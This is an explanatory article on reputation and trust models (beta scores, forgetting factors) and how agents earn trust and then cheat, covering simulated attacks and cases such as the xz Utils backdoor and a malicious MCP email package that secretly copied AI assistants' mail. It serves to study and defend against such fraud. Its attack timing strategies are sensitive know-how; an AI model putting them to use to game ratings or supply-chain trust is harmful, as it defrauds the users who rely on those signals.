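# Agents that earn a good reputation and then exploit it: what time-weighted ratings can and cannot prevent

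## What a reputation score records

A reputation system collects judgements of how people, firms or computer programs behaved in past dealings, and shows those judgements to anyone considering dealing with them. On the auction site eBay, the best-known example, buyers and sellers who have never met rate one another after a sale, and later traders read the ratings. Such systems partly take the place of courts online, where, as Jøsang and Ismail (2002) point out in *The Beta Reputation System*, it is often unclear which country's law covers a sale, and suing can cost more than the goods were worth. Traders also can't rely much on knowing each other. Dellarocas (2003), in *The Digitization of Word of Mouth*, cites an eBay data set in which 89% of buyer–seller pairs did business only once in five months. A seller may not mind losing one such buyer, but has reason to care about the ratings that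 future buyers will read.

Such a record is kept to predict how an agent (the usual word in this field for any participant, human or software) will behave. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, judge a system by how accurately its scores predict the quality of future dealings. But an agent can behave well until others trust it and then cheat. Researchers have tried for more than twenty years to reduce this problem, often by weighting recent conduct more heavily, but a clever cheat can adapt to that too.

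### Ratings, scores and thresholds

In a small hypothetical market for second-hand cameras, buyers pay in advance. After each sale, the buyer records a good rating if the camera arrived as described and a bad one if it did not. A formula called the trust model turns a seller's ratings into a score between 0 and 1. Buyers deal only with sellers who score at least 0.7, the trust threshold. The simplest score is the full-history average, which is the share of all ratings that are good. One seller has eight good ratings and two bad ones from ten sales, which gives a score of 0.8, so buyers keep buying from this seller.

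Real buyers rarely share one cut-off. In *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), the amount of business an agent attracts rises with both its score and the depth of the record behind it. A sharp threshold is easier to calculate with, and it keeps the feature that matters most here, that a seller loses business when its score falls.

Ratings also record past deals imperfectly. In the eBay data that Dellarocas cites, buyers left feedback on sellers 52.1% of the time, and 99.1% of their comments were positive. He leaves open whether this was because sellers were mostly honest or because buyers feared a bad rating in return. False and missing feedback is a separate problem from agents that build trust and then cheat, since agents can do that even when every buyer rates every deal truthfully.

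### The beta score

The plain average behaves oddly when ratings are few. It gives a seller with a single good rating a perfect 1, and it has no value at all for a seller with none. Jøsang and Ismail proposed a score that avoids both problems. After g good and b bad ratings,

trust = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2).

The camera seller with eight good ratings and two bad ones therefore scores 9/12, or 0.75, a little under the plain average. A seller with seven good ratings and one bad one scores 8/10, or 0.8. A newcomer starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one good rating and 3/4 after two. In this market, it must therefore first find a couple of buyers willing to take a chance on it.

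The formula assumes that each seller has an unknown probability p of dealing honestly, the same in every sale, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any ratings arrive. If the true value is p, the chance of a particular sequence of g good and b bad ratings is p^g × (1 − p)^b. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives a probability distribution for p proportional to that expression. This is a beta distribution, hence the score's name, and its mean is (g + 1)/(g + b + 2). In effect, every seller starts with one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one, whose influence fades as real ratings come in.

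The spread of the curve shows how uncertain the estimate is. For eight good ratings and two bad, the standard deviation is about 0.12, so the seller's true p could easily be 0.65 or 0.85. With eighty good and twenty bad, the mean is 0.79 and the standard deviation is only 0.04. In *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, Wang, Hang and Singh (2011) object to models that report a single probability, because one good outcome in two dealings and a hundred in two hundred both give 0.5, although the second record justifies far more confidence. Their model adds a second number, certainty, which grows with the amount of evidence and shrinks as the evidence conflicts.

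The beta score is still in use. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) adapts it to language models that negotiate. Each model counts the positive and negative things it has observed about the others.

### The assumption of a fixed probability

That derivation depends on p staying constant. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone call the beta model static in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (2009) because it gives each agent one fixed probability of success and treats every dealing as a draw with that probability.

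The order of the ratings therefore makes no difference to the score. A seller who cheated in its first two sales and was honest in the next eight scores 0.75, and so does a seller who was honest eight times and then cheated twice. Ignoring the order is correct if p is fixed, just as the order of heads and tails in ten tosses of a bent coin adds no information about how bent it is.

Some agents' behaviour depends little on the rewards or penalties they expect. Hazard and Singh, in *An Architectural Approach to Combining Trust and Reputation*, give the example of a busy web service with a set range of offerings and limited bandwidth. Its quality varies, but nobody decides at each request whether to serve the customer well. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that expected rewards and penalties have no effect on an agent's behaviour, though they allow that behaviour to be complex.

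A seller that chooses when to cheat does not have a fixed probability of dealing honestly, as the model assumes. Its honesty now depends on the price of the camera, how many more sales it expects to make and the score itself. Fifty good ratings for $40 cameras are weak evidence about a $4,000 one. More ratings of the same sort do not help, because they only refine the estimate of a fixed probability that the seller does not have. Worse, the error is systematic. A high score brings in larger orders and more trusting buyers, so the model can assign the highest probability to honesty when cheating would be most profitable.

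### Signalling and sanctioning

Whether this failure matters depends on what the designer wants from the system. Jurca, in *Truthful Reputation Mechanisms for Online Systems*, separates two roles of reputation. Signalling reveals an agent's hidden characteristics, such as skill or reliability. Sanctioning makes future partners aware of past cheating, so the cheat loses business. Hazard and Singh draw a similar line between capabilities (what an agent can do) and preferences (what it will do). Economists call the two underlying problems adverse selection (picking a bad partner because one cannot see its quality) and moral hazard (suffering because a partner is free to act against one's interests).

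Hazard and Singh illustrate the difference with two sellers of refurbished laptops. The first charges $400 for a laptop worth $500 to the buyer, and the second charges $350 for one worth $490. If both sellers have done the refurbishing, the buyer gains $100 from the first or $140 from the second, so choosing the wrong seller costs $40. But the buyer cannot check whether the work was done. Unrefurbished, the first laptop is worth only $200 and the second $250, so the buyer would lose $200 or $100. Skipping the work therefore costs the buyer $300 with the first seller and $240 with the second, and saves the sellers $150 and $80 respectively. In this market, making sellers do the work (sanctioning) matters much more than finding the better seller. The gap narrows when Hazard and Singh average the stakes over the buyer and both sellers, but sanctioning still matters more.

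The beta score is a tool for signalling. Wang and colleagues say that their own, related model is meant to tell good agents from bad, and not directly to make agents behave well. A designer who wants both cannot assume that a score that does the first well will also do the second. A long record improves signalling because it adds evidence, but it weakens sanctioning because each new rating changes the score less. One more bad rating takes the camera seller with eight good and two bad ratings from 0.75 to 0.69, which is below the threshold and puts the seller out of business for the time being. The same rating takes a seller with eighty good and twenty bad ratings from 0.794 to 0.786, which is still above the threshold.

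### Committed and opportunistic agents

Game theorists formalize the problem by assuming that there are different types of agent and that nobody can tell which is which. A committed agent is honest no matter how much it could gain at the moment by cheating, while an opportunistic agent is honest only when honesty benefits it more.

Dellarocas works through a simple auction. High-quality goods cost the seller 1 and are worth 3 to buyers, while low-quality goods cost nothing and are worth 1. Buyers bid what they expect the goods to be worth and pay before the seller ships. In a single sale, a seller known to be opportunistic will ship low quality. Buyers foresee this and bid 1, so the seller earns 1. If the seller could prove in advance that it would ship high quality, buyers would bid 3 and it would earn 2 after costs.

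A public record can partly substitute for proof. Suppose buyers think the seller may well be committed, and bid 3. An opportunistic seller can cheat and keep the whole 3 instead of 2, but if the rating reveals this, bids fall to 1 and it earns 1 less on every later sale than if it had stayed honest. With enough sales ahead, it does best by imitating the committed seller. This depends on buyers being unsure which type of seller they face. If they were certain from the start that the seller was opportunistic, they would bid 1 in every sale and it would gain nothing from a clean record.

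The threat of a bad rating can make an agent behave honestly even if it doesn't value honesty, and buyers are treated fairly for as long as that lasts. But the record cannot show whether a seller is committed to honesty or only imitating it. With eighty good ratings and no bad ones, both kinds of seller score 81/82, or about 0.99. They behave differently only when cheating would gain them more or lose them less future business, and by then the imitator has a high score to exploit.

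A good score is an asset that brings in business for as long as its owner keeps it, but the owner can also use it up by cheating. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good feedback, which they had earned partly by rating each other and partly through honest sales that served as an investment in the fraud. The buyer grew suspicious just before paying, and the sale fell through.

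Gatta and colleagues use the same idea to model a software agent that sells services. At each moment the agent can carry on honestly, or it can take a share of the money it is handling, start again from a damaged position and pay a cost to rebuild. A better reputation gives the agent more future income to lose, but also more money to take. Reputation alone keeps the agent honest only if what it would lose, including the cost of rebuilding, exceeds what it could take. That condition may fail where an agent can cheaply drop its old name and recover its trade under a new one.

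### The dilemma of memory

The most obvious thing a designer can adjust is how far back the score counts ratings. The two camera sellers from earlier have the same totals, but one cheated in its first two sales and the other in its last two. Both score 0.75 on their full records. A beta score computed from only the latest two ratings is 0.75 for the seller who has since been honest and 0.25 for the one who has just started cheating. Counting only recent ratings would clearly be an improvement if sellers changed their behavior only once and permanently.

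With a short memory, an opportunistic seller's bad ratings soon stop counting. The early cheat's two bad ratings have already dropped out, and the recent cheat needs only two honest sales to clear its own and return to 0.75. Shortening the memory therefore keeps old good conduct from hiding new cheating, but it also removes old cheating from the record.

Reputation systems that rely on long-term history without distinguishing old acts from recent ones can let cheats escape the consequences, according to Hoffman and colleagues. Dellarocas adds that established sellers will be tempted to cheat every now and then if buyers look at their entire history, and he argues for publishing only recent feedback. But a short memory also leaves less evidence to judge by. When a score is based on only two ratings, a single unfair complaint lowers an honest seller's score from 0.75 to 0.5, which is below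 the threshold. Wang and colleagues treat the rate of forgetting as a trade-off between accuracy and evidence, where the right rate depends on how quickly agents change.

When agents' behaviour changes for reasons unrelated to their ratings, a designer can decide how quickly to discount old ratings by testing several settings on past data. The choice is harder with an opportunistic agent, which can work out how long past ratings count and time its cheating accordingly.

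## Ways to build trust and then cheat

An opportunistic agent can choose when to cheat, and often whether to keep its name afterwards. *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) lists several of the main patterns and tests most of them in a simulated market. Each pattern depends on some property of the score or the market.

In the camera market, for example, buyers use the beta score and deal only with sellers who score at least 0.7. Suppose a typical camera sells for $40 and costs the seller $30. An honest sale then earns $10, while taking the money and shipping nothing earns $40.

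### The main patterns

In exit cheating, a seller deals honestly until it is ready to leave the market, then cheats as many buyers as it can and disappears. A bad rating hurts a seller only by reducing its future sales, and this seller doesn't want any. A seller with ten good ratings has a burst of four, meaning it can complete four cheats before its score falls below the threshold. With fifty good ratings the burst is 21, because twenty bad ratings only bring the score down to 51/72, or 0.708. So a score that counts the whole history lets the sellers with the longest good records steal the most before they leave. Kerr and Cohen say that exit cheating is extremely difficult to combat and affects most systems.

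A seller can also build its record on cheap goods and cheat on expensive ones. After fifty honest sales of $40 cameras, which earn it $500 in all, it offers a $4,000 camera and ships nothing. Its score falls from 0.98 to 0.96. A bad rating for a $40 sale would have lowered the score by the same amount, because the beta score doesn't weight ratings by price. Kerr and Cohen call this weakness value imbalance. The seller can then stay and cheat twenty more buyers before its score falls below the threshold.

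A seller can also exploit the delay before bad ratings appear, in what is called a reputation lag attack. Suppose a seller with fifty good ratings makes one sale a day, and buyers take 14 days to find out whether a camera is coming and rate the seller. When the seller starts cheating, buyers have not yet rated its last 14 honest sales, so good ratings keep coming in for two weeks. The score rises from 0.981 to 0.985 in that time, while the seller cheats a buyer every day. Then the bad ratings start, and the 27th takes the score below 0.7. By then the seller has cheated 40 buyers, 13 more than if ratings had appeared at once.

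Once all its ratings are in, the same seller has 64 good ones, 40 bad ones and a score of 0.61. It would need 31 honest sales to get back to 0.7, but only two if it opened a new account. Re-entry works because ratings belong to a name and a new name costs little or nothing. A newcomer's starting score of 1/2 is also better than that of anyone with more bad ratings than good. Proving who holds an account doesn't solve this. Such's *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* explains that a buyer can be certain of dealing with the holder of one account without knowing that the same agent holds, or used to hold, another. A designer could give all newcomers a worse start, but honest newcomers would suffer too. Hoffman and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between resisting agents whose behaviour swings back and forth and accepting agents that are new or have misbehaved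 before. Some agents with poor records are honest but had a run of network failures.

A seller can also cheat selectively, which Such calls discrimination. A seller that cheats one buyer in ten will keep a score of about 0.9. If the victims all come from one small group, members of that group lose their money every time they deal with the seller, even though its score looks excellent. Every rating is truthful, but a single score averages over buyers whom the seller treats differently.

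A seller that wants to keep trading under the same name can alternate between dealing honestly and cheating, so that its score never stays below the threshold for long. This is cyclic cheating, also called the con-man, on-off or oscillation attack. It works because new good ratings make up for old bad ones.

Many real schemes would mix these patterns. A seller might earn its ratings on cheap cameras, switch to expensive ones, cheat for the two weeks before anyone notices, and then open a new account. When an experiment tests a scheme that exploits several weaknesses at once, the profit may come from only one of them.

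### Kerr and Cohen's simulated market

Designers of trust models had usually tested them against sellers that cheat at random. Kerr and Cohen instead tested them against sellers that try to beat the system. They built a market with 100 buyers and three groups of 250 sellers. One group was always honest, one cheated at random half the time, and one used whichever attack they were testing. The market had 1,000 products, most of them cheap. Each seller could supply at most ten, and each buyer needed up to five a day.

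All sellers charged the same price for a given product, and a quarter of that price was profit. A seller who shipped nothing therefore earned four times as much from a sale as an honest seller did. Buyers paid first and learned 14 days later whether the seller had cheated them. Every 100 days, some of the buyers and honest sellers left and newcomers replaced them, while the cheats stayed and opened or closed accounts as their strategy required.

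Kerr and Cohen ran this market with five trust models, one at a time:

- In Tran and Cohen's model, each buyer learns only from its own purchases.
- The Beta model is the beta score, calculated from the reports of all buyers.
- TRAVOS also uses the beta distribution, but a buyer relies on its own experience if it has enough. Otherwise it asks others and discounts each report according to how accurate that buyer's earlier reports were.
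- Yu and Singh's model likewise starts from the buyer's own experience and turns to others when that is insufficient. It keeps a separate measure of how much the buyer doesn't know.
- Basic Trunits makes sellers pledge units of trust for each sale, in proportion to its value, and a cheat forfeits them.

The simulation ran for 1,000 days. The table shows the average attacker's profit over the last 500 days as a percentage of the average honest seller's. A value above 100% means cheating was more profitable than honesty.

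| Sellers' strategy | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cheating | 121.9% | 62.9% | 57.6% | 82.4% | 0.0% |
| Reputation lag | 138.7% | 59.2% | 73.8% | 269.7% | 101.2% |
| Value imbalance | 146.3% | 126.2% | 225.1% | 199.9% | 35.3% |
| Re-entry | 5,573.4% | 229.0% | 310.0% | 263.4% | 291.7% |
| Proliferation | 332.2% | 307.3% | 318.0% | 491.8% | 520.6% |
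| Several attacks at once | 6,765.1% | 288.3% | 613.0% | 723.4% | 577.7% |

Four of the five models were effective against random cheats. Tran and Cohen's was not, and Kerr and Cohen say this market is particularly hard for it. A buyer that learns only from its own purchases has little information when sellers come and go and the range of products is wide.

In the lag attack, sellers were honest for 45 days, cheated for 15, and then abandoned their accounts and opened new ones. Against Yu and Singh's model, they sold about as much as honest sellers (100.7%) but made 269.7% of honest sellers' profit. Since a cheat earns four times as much as an honest sale, these figures imply that about 56% of their sales by value were cheats, although they cheated on only a quarter of the days. Against the Beta model, the same attack earned 59.2% of an honest seller's profit, slightly less than cheating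 at random.

The value-imbalance sellers kept their accounts. They were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones, but tried to keep the ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a minimum. Against the Beta model they sold a fifth less than honest sellers and still earned 26% more. Against TRAVOS they earned more than twice as much as honest sellers.

Kerr and Cohen found the proliferation attack while running their experiments. A seller opens many accounts and offers the same goods through all of them. If one honest rival makes a single offer and the attacker makes nine, a buyer who chooses at random among equally rated sellers will pick the attacker nine times out of ten. Sellers using this tactic shipped everything they sold, so buyers got what they paid for, but honest rivals lost most of their trade.

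### Why some attacks failed

The lag attack worked on the Beta model and TRAVOS at first, but not after the attackers came back under new names. Kerr and Cohen suggest that by then buyers had already found sellers they could trust and preferred them to strangers. Buyers found good sellers quickly because everyone in this market shared honest reports. When the returning attackers behaved honestly to earn trust, they got little business because other sellers already had better records. The attack therefore failed mainly because buyers already knew enough honest sellers, and the Beta model might do worse in a market with few such sellers or one where buyers share less information.

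TRAVOS did worse than the Beta model because of its precautions against lying. A TRAVOS buyer believes another buyer's reports only to the extent that earlier ones proved accurate, which slows learning when everyone tells the truth. In the value-imbalance attack, TRAVOS probably also did worse because a buyer who knows a seller well stops consulting other buyers. When that seller begins to cheat, the buyer ignores the others' warnings and discovers the cheating only by being cheated. A long personal history, like a long record in the camera market, gave too much weight to old good conduct.

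Basic Trunits resisted value imbalance because a seller's gains and losses depend on the size of the sale. It failed the lag test, at 101.2%, because new accounts received a starting supply of units and the attackers kept opening new accounts. Its requirement to pledge units until the buyer reports back should otherwise protect it from lag.

Re-entry attackers never dealt honestly. They opened an account, cheated for a while and then opened another. Yet against the Beta model they made 229.0% of an honest seller's profit, nearly four times as much as the lag attackers, who earned ratings before cheating. Kerr and Cohen's explanation is that a seller who never ships can advertise every product in the market, including those it couldn't supply. With so many false offers, buyers rarely come across an honest seller and so don't learn whom to rely on. Avoiding the accounts that cheated them doesn't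 help, because the attackers have dropped those accounts. Changing how a score weights old ratings wouldn't stop these sellers, because they have no old ratings.

In the last test, each attacker ran all the attacks except proliferation at the same time, on separate accounts, so it didn't need to know which trust model the buyers were using. Accounts whose attack failed lay idle at no cost while the others made money. Under every model, the attacker made more profit than an honest seller, from nearly three times as much to almost 68 times. Keeping the trust model secret is therefore not much of a defence where accounts are free.

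These experiments can expose weaknesses, but a model that withstood an attack isn't necessarily safe. Kerr and Cohen chose plausible settings, such as 45 honest days and 15 dishonest ones, without tuning them, so a better-timed lag attack might beat the Beta model too. The market made the models' task easier in one way, since buyers always reported honestly and received everyone else's reports. It also made the task harder, because two thirds of the sellers were cheats of some kind. Kerr and Cohen reply that successful cheating would attract more cheats anyway, and that a model should still protect buyers when cheats are common. But the exact percentages would surely change in a market with fewer cheats. Kerr and Cohen also didn't compare different rates of forgetting, so the table doesn't show how much a shorter memory would have helped. Nor did they test a final exit on its own, because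 the attackers always came back.

### The best order of moves when news travels slowly

Sirur and Muller, in *The Reputation Lag Attack*, object to how Kerr and Cohen tested the lag attack. Every buyer in the test market waited the same 14 days to learn the outcome of a purchase, and the news then reached everyone else at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of slow news. Sirur and Muller also see no reason why a lag attacker must behave honestly first. They define a lag attack more broadly, as any case in which someone accepts a deal they would have refused with full and current information. Under this definition, the "re-entry" sellers were also lag attackers, and the finding that re-entry beats lag mostly reflects how Kerr and Cohen separated the two attacks.

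In Sirur and Muller's model, users come into contact at random times and pass on what they know about an attacker. The attacker also gets opportunities to act at random times, and at each one it can deal honestly with a user, cheat a user or do nothing. Users calculate the attacker's score from the good and bad acts they have heard about, and refuse to deal with it if the score is too low. The formula can be almost anything, provided that each good report raises the score, each bad report lowers it, nothing else affects it, and users accept an attacker they know nothing about.

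Under these conditions, the attacker can do no better than to complete all its honest deals first, then wait, and then cheat until users reject it. If a plan has a cheat just before an honest deal, the attacker can swap the two. The honest deal then happens earlier, so at every later moment at least as many users have heard of it. The cheat happens later, so no more users have heard of it than before. Each user's score for the attacker is therefore at least as high as under the old plan. By the same reasoning, the attacker can move waiting periods to after the honest deals and before the cheats. Repeating these swaps puts the three phases of any plan in order without lowering any user's score. The proof applies to plans in which no user refuses the attacker, and the best plan meets this condition anyway.

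Each step of the proof relies on the score ignoring the age of good and bad acts. If the score discounts old acts, moving an honest deal earlier still lets more users hear of it, but the deal counts for less by the time the attacker starts cheating. The swap may then lower the score, so the proof no longer holds. A full-history average and a plain beta score ignore age, but a beta score with a forgetting factor does not.

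This doesn't prove that forgetting defeats the attack. Sirur and Muller at one point call time-dependent judgement a simple but effective remedy, but their conclusion says only that it may make a system somewhat more resistant. That caution seems right, because discounting old ratings doesn't make new ones arrive sooner. Kerr and Cohen's lag attackers cheated for 15 days, and buyers needed 14 days to find out. When a seller abandoned its account, almost all its ratings were still good, and a score computed from good ratings is high however one weights them. Forgetting helps once some bad ratings have arrived, because they outweigh the older good ones sooner.

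Faster communication is a more direct remedy. Sirur and Muller prove that once news of the honest deals has spread, more frequent contact between users never makes a lag attack more likely to succeed. They also show that deciding whether an attacker can fit in a given number of cheats is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This offers designers little reassurance, because Kerr and Cohen's attackers made plenty of money with settings that nobody had optimized.

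*The Reputation Lag Attack*, Sirur's 2022 summary of doctoral research, reports simulations of the model. Attackers that made honest deals at random moments gained no unfair advantage, and those that waited at random did worse, because news of their cheats spread while they were idle. Attackers that had to deal honestly first, then wait, then cheat outperformed all the earlier strategies. A fast enough attacker could carry out the maximum number of cheats after waiting only about as long as news of a single deal took to spread. The attacker's speed mattered most, and picking victims who were badly placed to spread the news helped only slightly.

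Sirur distinguishes propagation lag, the time a judgement takes to reach other users, from evaluation lag, the time a victim takes to realize that something is wrong. A central site such as eBay can make propagation lag very short, but it doesn't shorten evaluation lag, which the cheat may lengthen by hiding the damage.

Sirur and Muller know of no well-reported lag attack outside simulations. They suspect that some have occurred and that people misclassified them, for example as fraud with fake accounts. Real cases of earning trust and then abusing it are easier to find, though they rarely match one pattern exactly.

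### Sellers leaving eBay and darknet markets

The best statistical evidence comes from eBay. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) studied the feedback histories of a panel of sellers and found that they received more negative feedback than their lifetime average just before leaving the site. Sellers with lower reputations were also more likely to leave.

A seller who has decided to leave and cheats on the way out would produce this record, but so would an honest seller whose business is failing, who ships late because money is short, collects complaints and then gives up. The bad ratings may also have come first and driven the seller out. These explanations are hard to tell apart because feedback shows that buyers were unhappy but not why the seller disappointed them. The result does show that a seller's latest ratings can differ noticeably from its lifetime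 average, so it makes sense to look at them separately.

Cabral and Hortacsu also found that a seller's sales grew by an average of 5% a week before the first bad rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. Later bad ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and had much less effect on sales. One reading is that sellers work to protect a clean record and make less effort once they lose it. Again, the pattern would look similar if a seller's service was getting worse for other reasons. But the drop in sales confirms that buyers reacted to ratings, which is necessary for the threat of a bad rating to deter sellers from cheating.

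Exit cheating is much less ambiguous on darknet markets, hidden websites where people trade drugs and other illegal goods. Customers can't easily go to the police. Vendors with good ratings have kept taking orders after they stopped shipping, and market operators have also stolen from their users. These sites often hold a buyer's payment in escrow until the goods arrive. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then one of the largest markets, shut it down and kept the bitcoin they were holding for users. Escrow had protected buyers from dishonest vendors, but it required everyone to trust the operators instead. Evolution's ratings covered only vendors, so even a perfect trust model based on those ratings would have given no warning of the operators' theft.

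### The xz Utils maintainer

In open-source software, trust often means permission to change a program that many others use. The best-documented abuse of that trust involved xz Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs the events from public messages and records of code changes.

Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless first contribution in October 2021 and kept sending useful ones. Lasse Collin, who had run the project for years as an unpaid hobby, accepted them. From April 2022, messages under two other names complained that the work was going too slowly and pressed Collin to hand over to a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems, among other things, limited what he could do, and that Tan might take on a larger role. By the end of June he was calling Tan practically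 a co-maintainer already. Cox thinks the people complaining were probably invented, partly because many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet.

By 30 December 2022, Tan could add code directly. Co-maintainers didn't need anyone to approve their contributions (The Intercept, 2024). Tan published a first release in March 2023 and later gained control of the project's web page. In February 2024, about 28 months after the first contribution, Tan added hidden code that would have let the attacker run commands on many of the machines that installed it. Tan and at least one other apparently invented person then urged Linux distributors to adopt the new version. Andres Freund, a software developer, found the hidden code in late March, about five weeks after it was added, and several distributors withdrew the release.

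Collin made a personal judgement, under pressure and without any score, about someone who had been helping him. If other developers had rated each of Tan's contributions, nearly all the ratings before February 2024 would have been good, so a full-history average and a score based only on the last six months would both have been high. Discounting old ratings can't reveal a first betrayal, because until then the recent record is as good as the old one. A possible exception is a change from June 2023, which provided something that the hidden code later needed. But Cox says that it could have been an innocent improvement, and even a careful reviewer might have rated it good.

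The case also resembles value imbalance. Tan earned trust through small changes that Collin could check, then used it to publish a whole release that others installed with much less scrutiny. Each contribution was probably accurate evidence of Tan's skill, but weak evidence of how Tan would use control of the project. The invented complainers show another gap in ratings, since they helped Tan by persuading Collin to grant more access, not by rating Tan's work.

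### A package for AI assistants that turned malicious

A shorter version of the same pattern appeared in September 2025 in postmark-mcp, a package on the public software library npm. The package let an AI assistant send email through Postmark, an email delivery service, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting assistants to outside tools. According to Koi, the security company that reported the problem, the first 15 versions worked as they should. Version 1.0.16 began sending a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in the public malware records of OSV, also lists 1.0.16 as the version that turned malicious.

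The postmark-mcp package was harmless for only about two days. The security company Snyk dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. Postmark, which had nothing to do with the package, says the package's author built trust over 15 versions. Koi describes the package as a tool that had become part of developers' daily work and warns that such tools can be legitimate for months before becoming malicious, but the dates don't support that account in this case.

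Fifteen harmless releases would give a beta score of 16/17, or 0.94. But the author could publish them as quickly as he liked, and nobody had much time to find faults in any of them, so counting each release as an independent test would make this record look far stronger than it was. Counting only the latest ten would have given 11/12, or 0.92, which is just as misleading. Requiring a minimum period of use before anyone relied on the package would have been more informative, though the xz case shows that a patient attacker can meet that requirement too.

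Users' trust may also have come only partly from the releases. Koi notes that the author copied Postmark's publicly available code and published it under the same name, so some users probably trusted the package because they thought it was Postmark's. To that extent, the attack relied on impersonation, and the package's own record hardly mattered.

The damage is uncertain too. Koi put downloads at 1,500 a week and, assuming that a fifth of them were in active use, guessed that about 300 organizations were using the package. ThaiCERT reports a little over 1,643 downloads in total before npm stopped offering it. Neither figure shows how many people sent email through a malicious version.

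A rating system would have struggled to catch this even after version 1.0.16. Emails still reached their recipients, so a user or AI assistant that rated each dealing by its visible result would have kept giving good ratings. The cheat had created this evaluation lag on purpose, and it could have lasted indefinitely. Koi found the change because its software checks what new versions of a package do, and flagged this one as suspicious. The package was gone from npm by 25 September, but copies already installed kept working and forwarding their users' email.

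## How much of the past a score should count

When an agent receives a bad rating, the trust model combines it with the good ratings already on record. The weight given to each rating determines how many times an agent can cheat before it loses its good reputation, and how soon those cheats stop affecting its score. Trust models use several different rules to set these weights.

### The weighting rules

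In the formulas below, n is the number of ratings a seller has received so far, and r_k is the kth of them, counted as 1 if good and 0 if bad. The full-history average gives them all equal weight:

score = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n) / n.

This uses all the evidence, as does the plain beta score, which adds its two imaginary ratings.

A window of size N averages only the latest N ratings:

score = (r_(n−N+1) + … + r_n) / N.

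Averaging only the last N ratings limits how much old good conduct can protect a seller's score, but it also means that bad ratings stop counting abruptly. With a window of ten, a bad rating lowers the score by 0.1 until ten more ratings have come in, and then has no effect. A seller who knows N can work out which sale will remove a bad rating from its score.

Other models keep every rating but give the later ones more weight. Salehi-Abari and White, in *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models*, set out the formulas of two of them, Regret and FIRE. Both use ratings from −1 to 1, but the weights work in the same way on a scale from 0 to 1. In Regret, which its designers built for online commerce, a rating's weight grows in proportion to the time t_k at which the buyer gave it:

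weight of rating k = t_k / (t_1 + t_2 + … + t_n).

If a rating's weight is proportional to its day number, the rating from day 20 counts twice as much as the one from day 10, but the rating from day 1,020 counts only 1% more than the one from day 1,010. The newest rating's share of the score also shrinks as the record grows. For a seller who gets one rating a day from day 1, it falls from about 2% after 100 ratings to 0.2% after 1,000. The weights also depend on which day counts as day 1. If it is the day the market opens, and a seller joins on day 3,000, the ratings from that seller's first hundred days get almost equal weights.

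FIRE, a later model, takes over Regret's method of averaging direct experience but replaces these weights, because they do not really reflect how recent a rating is. At time t, FIRE weights each rating by

e^(−(t − t_k)/λ),

and divides by the sum of all the weights. Only a rating's age now matters. The designer chooses λ to suit the pace of the market. With λ set at ten days, a rating loses half its weight in about a week and is down to 37% after ten days.

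The beta score can also forget. Jøsang and Ismail included a forgetting factor, f, in their original design. The system stores two totals for each seller, G for good ratings and B for bad ones. When a new rating arrives, it multiplies both totals by f and then adds 1 to the appropriate one. The score is

trust = (G + 1) / (G + B + 2).

With f = 1, this is the plain beta score, and with f = 0 only the latest rating counts. The rule requires storing only the two totals, while a window requires a list of past ratings.

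### Effective memory

With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the newest rating has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, the one before that 0.81, and so on. However long the record, these weights never add up to more than

1 + f + f² + … = 1 / (1 − f).

This sum, the effective memory, is 2 ratings for a factor of 0.5, 10 for 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. With a factor of 0.9, the score of a seller with a thousand sales is therefore based on about as much evidence as the plain beta score of a seller with ten.

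With an effective memory of ten, the latest ten ratings carry 65% of the total weight and older ones share the other 35%. A bad rating fades gradually, whereas a window of ten would drop it after ten more ratings.

Because the amount of evidence is limited and the two imaginary ratings never fade, even a seller with only good ratings can score no higher than (2 − f)/(3 − 2f). That is 0.917 for a factor of 0.9, 0.81 for 0.7 and 0.75 for 0.5. A factor of 0.5 with a trust threshold of 0.8 would permanently shut out every seller, so designers have to choose the factor and the threshold together.

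Jøsang and Ismail illustrate the factor's effect with an agent that gets 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones. If old ratings don't fade, the score falls to 0.5 only after all 25 bad ratings. With a factor of 0.9, it drops below 0.5 after seven bad ratings, and with a factor of 0.7, after two.

### Forgetting by rating or by the clock

Jøsang and Ismail's factor discounts older ratings each time a new one arrives, while FIRE's weights fall as time passes. The two methods have the same effect for a seller who gets ratings at a steady pace, but they differ for sellers who are very busy or who stop trading for a while.

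If older ratings lose weight with each new rating rather than with time, a busy seller's past soon stops affecting its score. When each new rating multiplies the weight of earlier ones by 0.9, a bad rating falls to a tenth of its original weight after 22 more sales. A seller with fifty sales a day reaches that point within a day, while a seller with one sale a month needs almost two years. A dishonest seller can speed this up by making many small honest sales. An idle seller's score does not change, so the seller can return after two years with the good score it left with, even if the business has changed hands.

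When ratings lose weight as time passes, a seller's score can change while the seller is inactive, and the change depends on the formula. For example, if a beta score loses a tenth of its evidence every day, a month of inactivity lowers the score of a seller with a long, perfect record from 0.917 to 0.59, and the seller has to win back its customers. The same month raises the score of a seller with a long, entirely bad record from 0.08 to 0.41. Both scores drift towards 1/2, the score of a newcomer. Waiting alone can't lift a bad seller above a threshold higher than 1/2, but it gradually gives the seller a fresh start without opening a new account.

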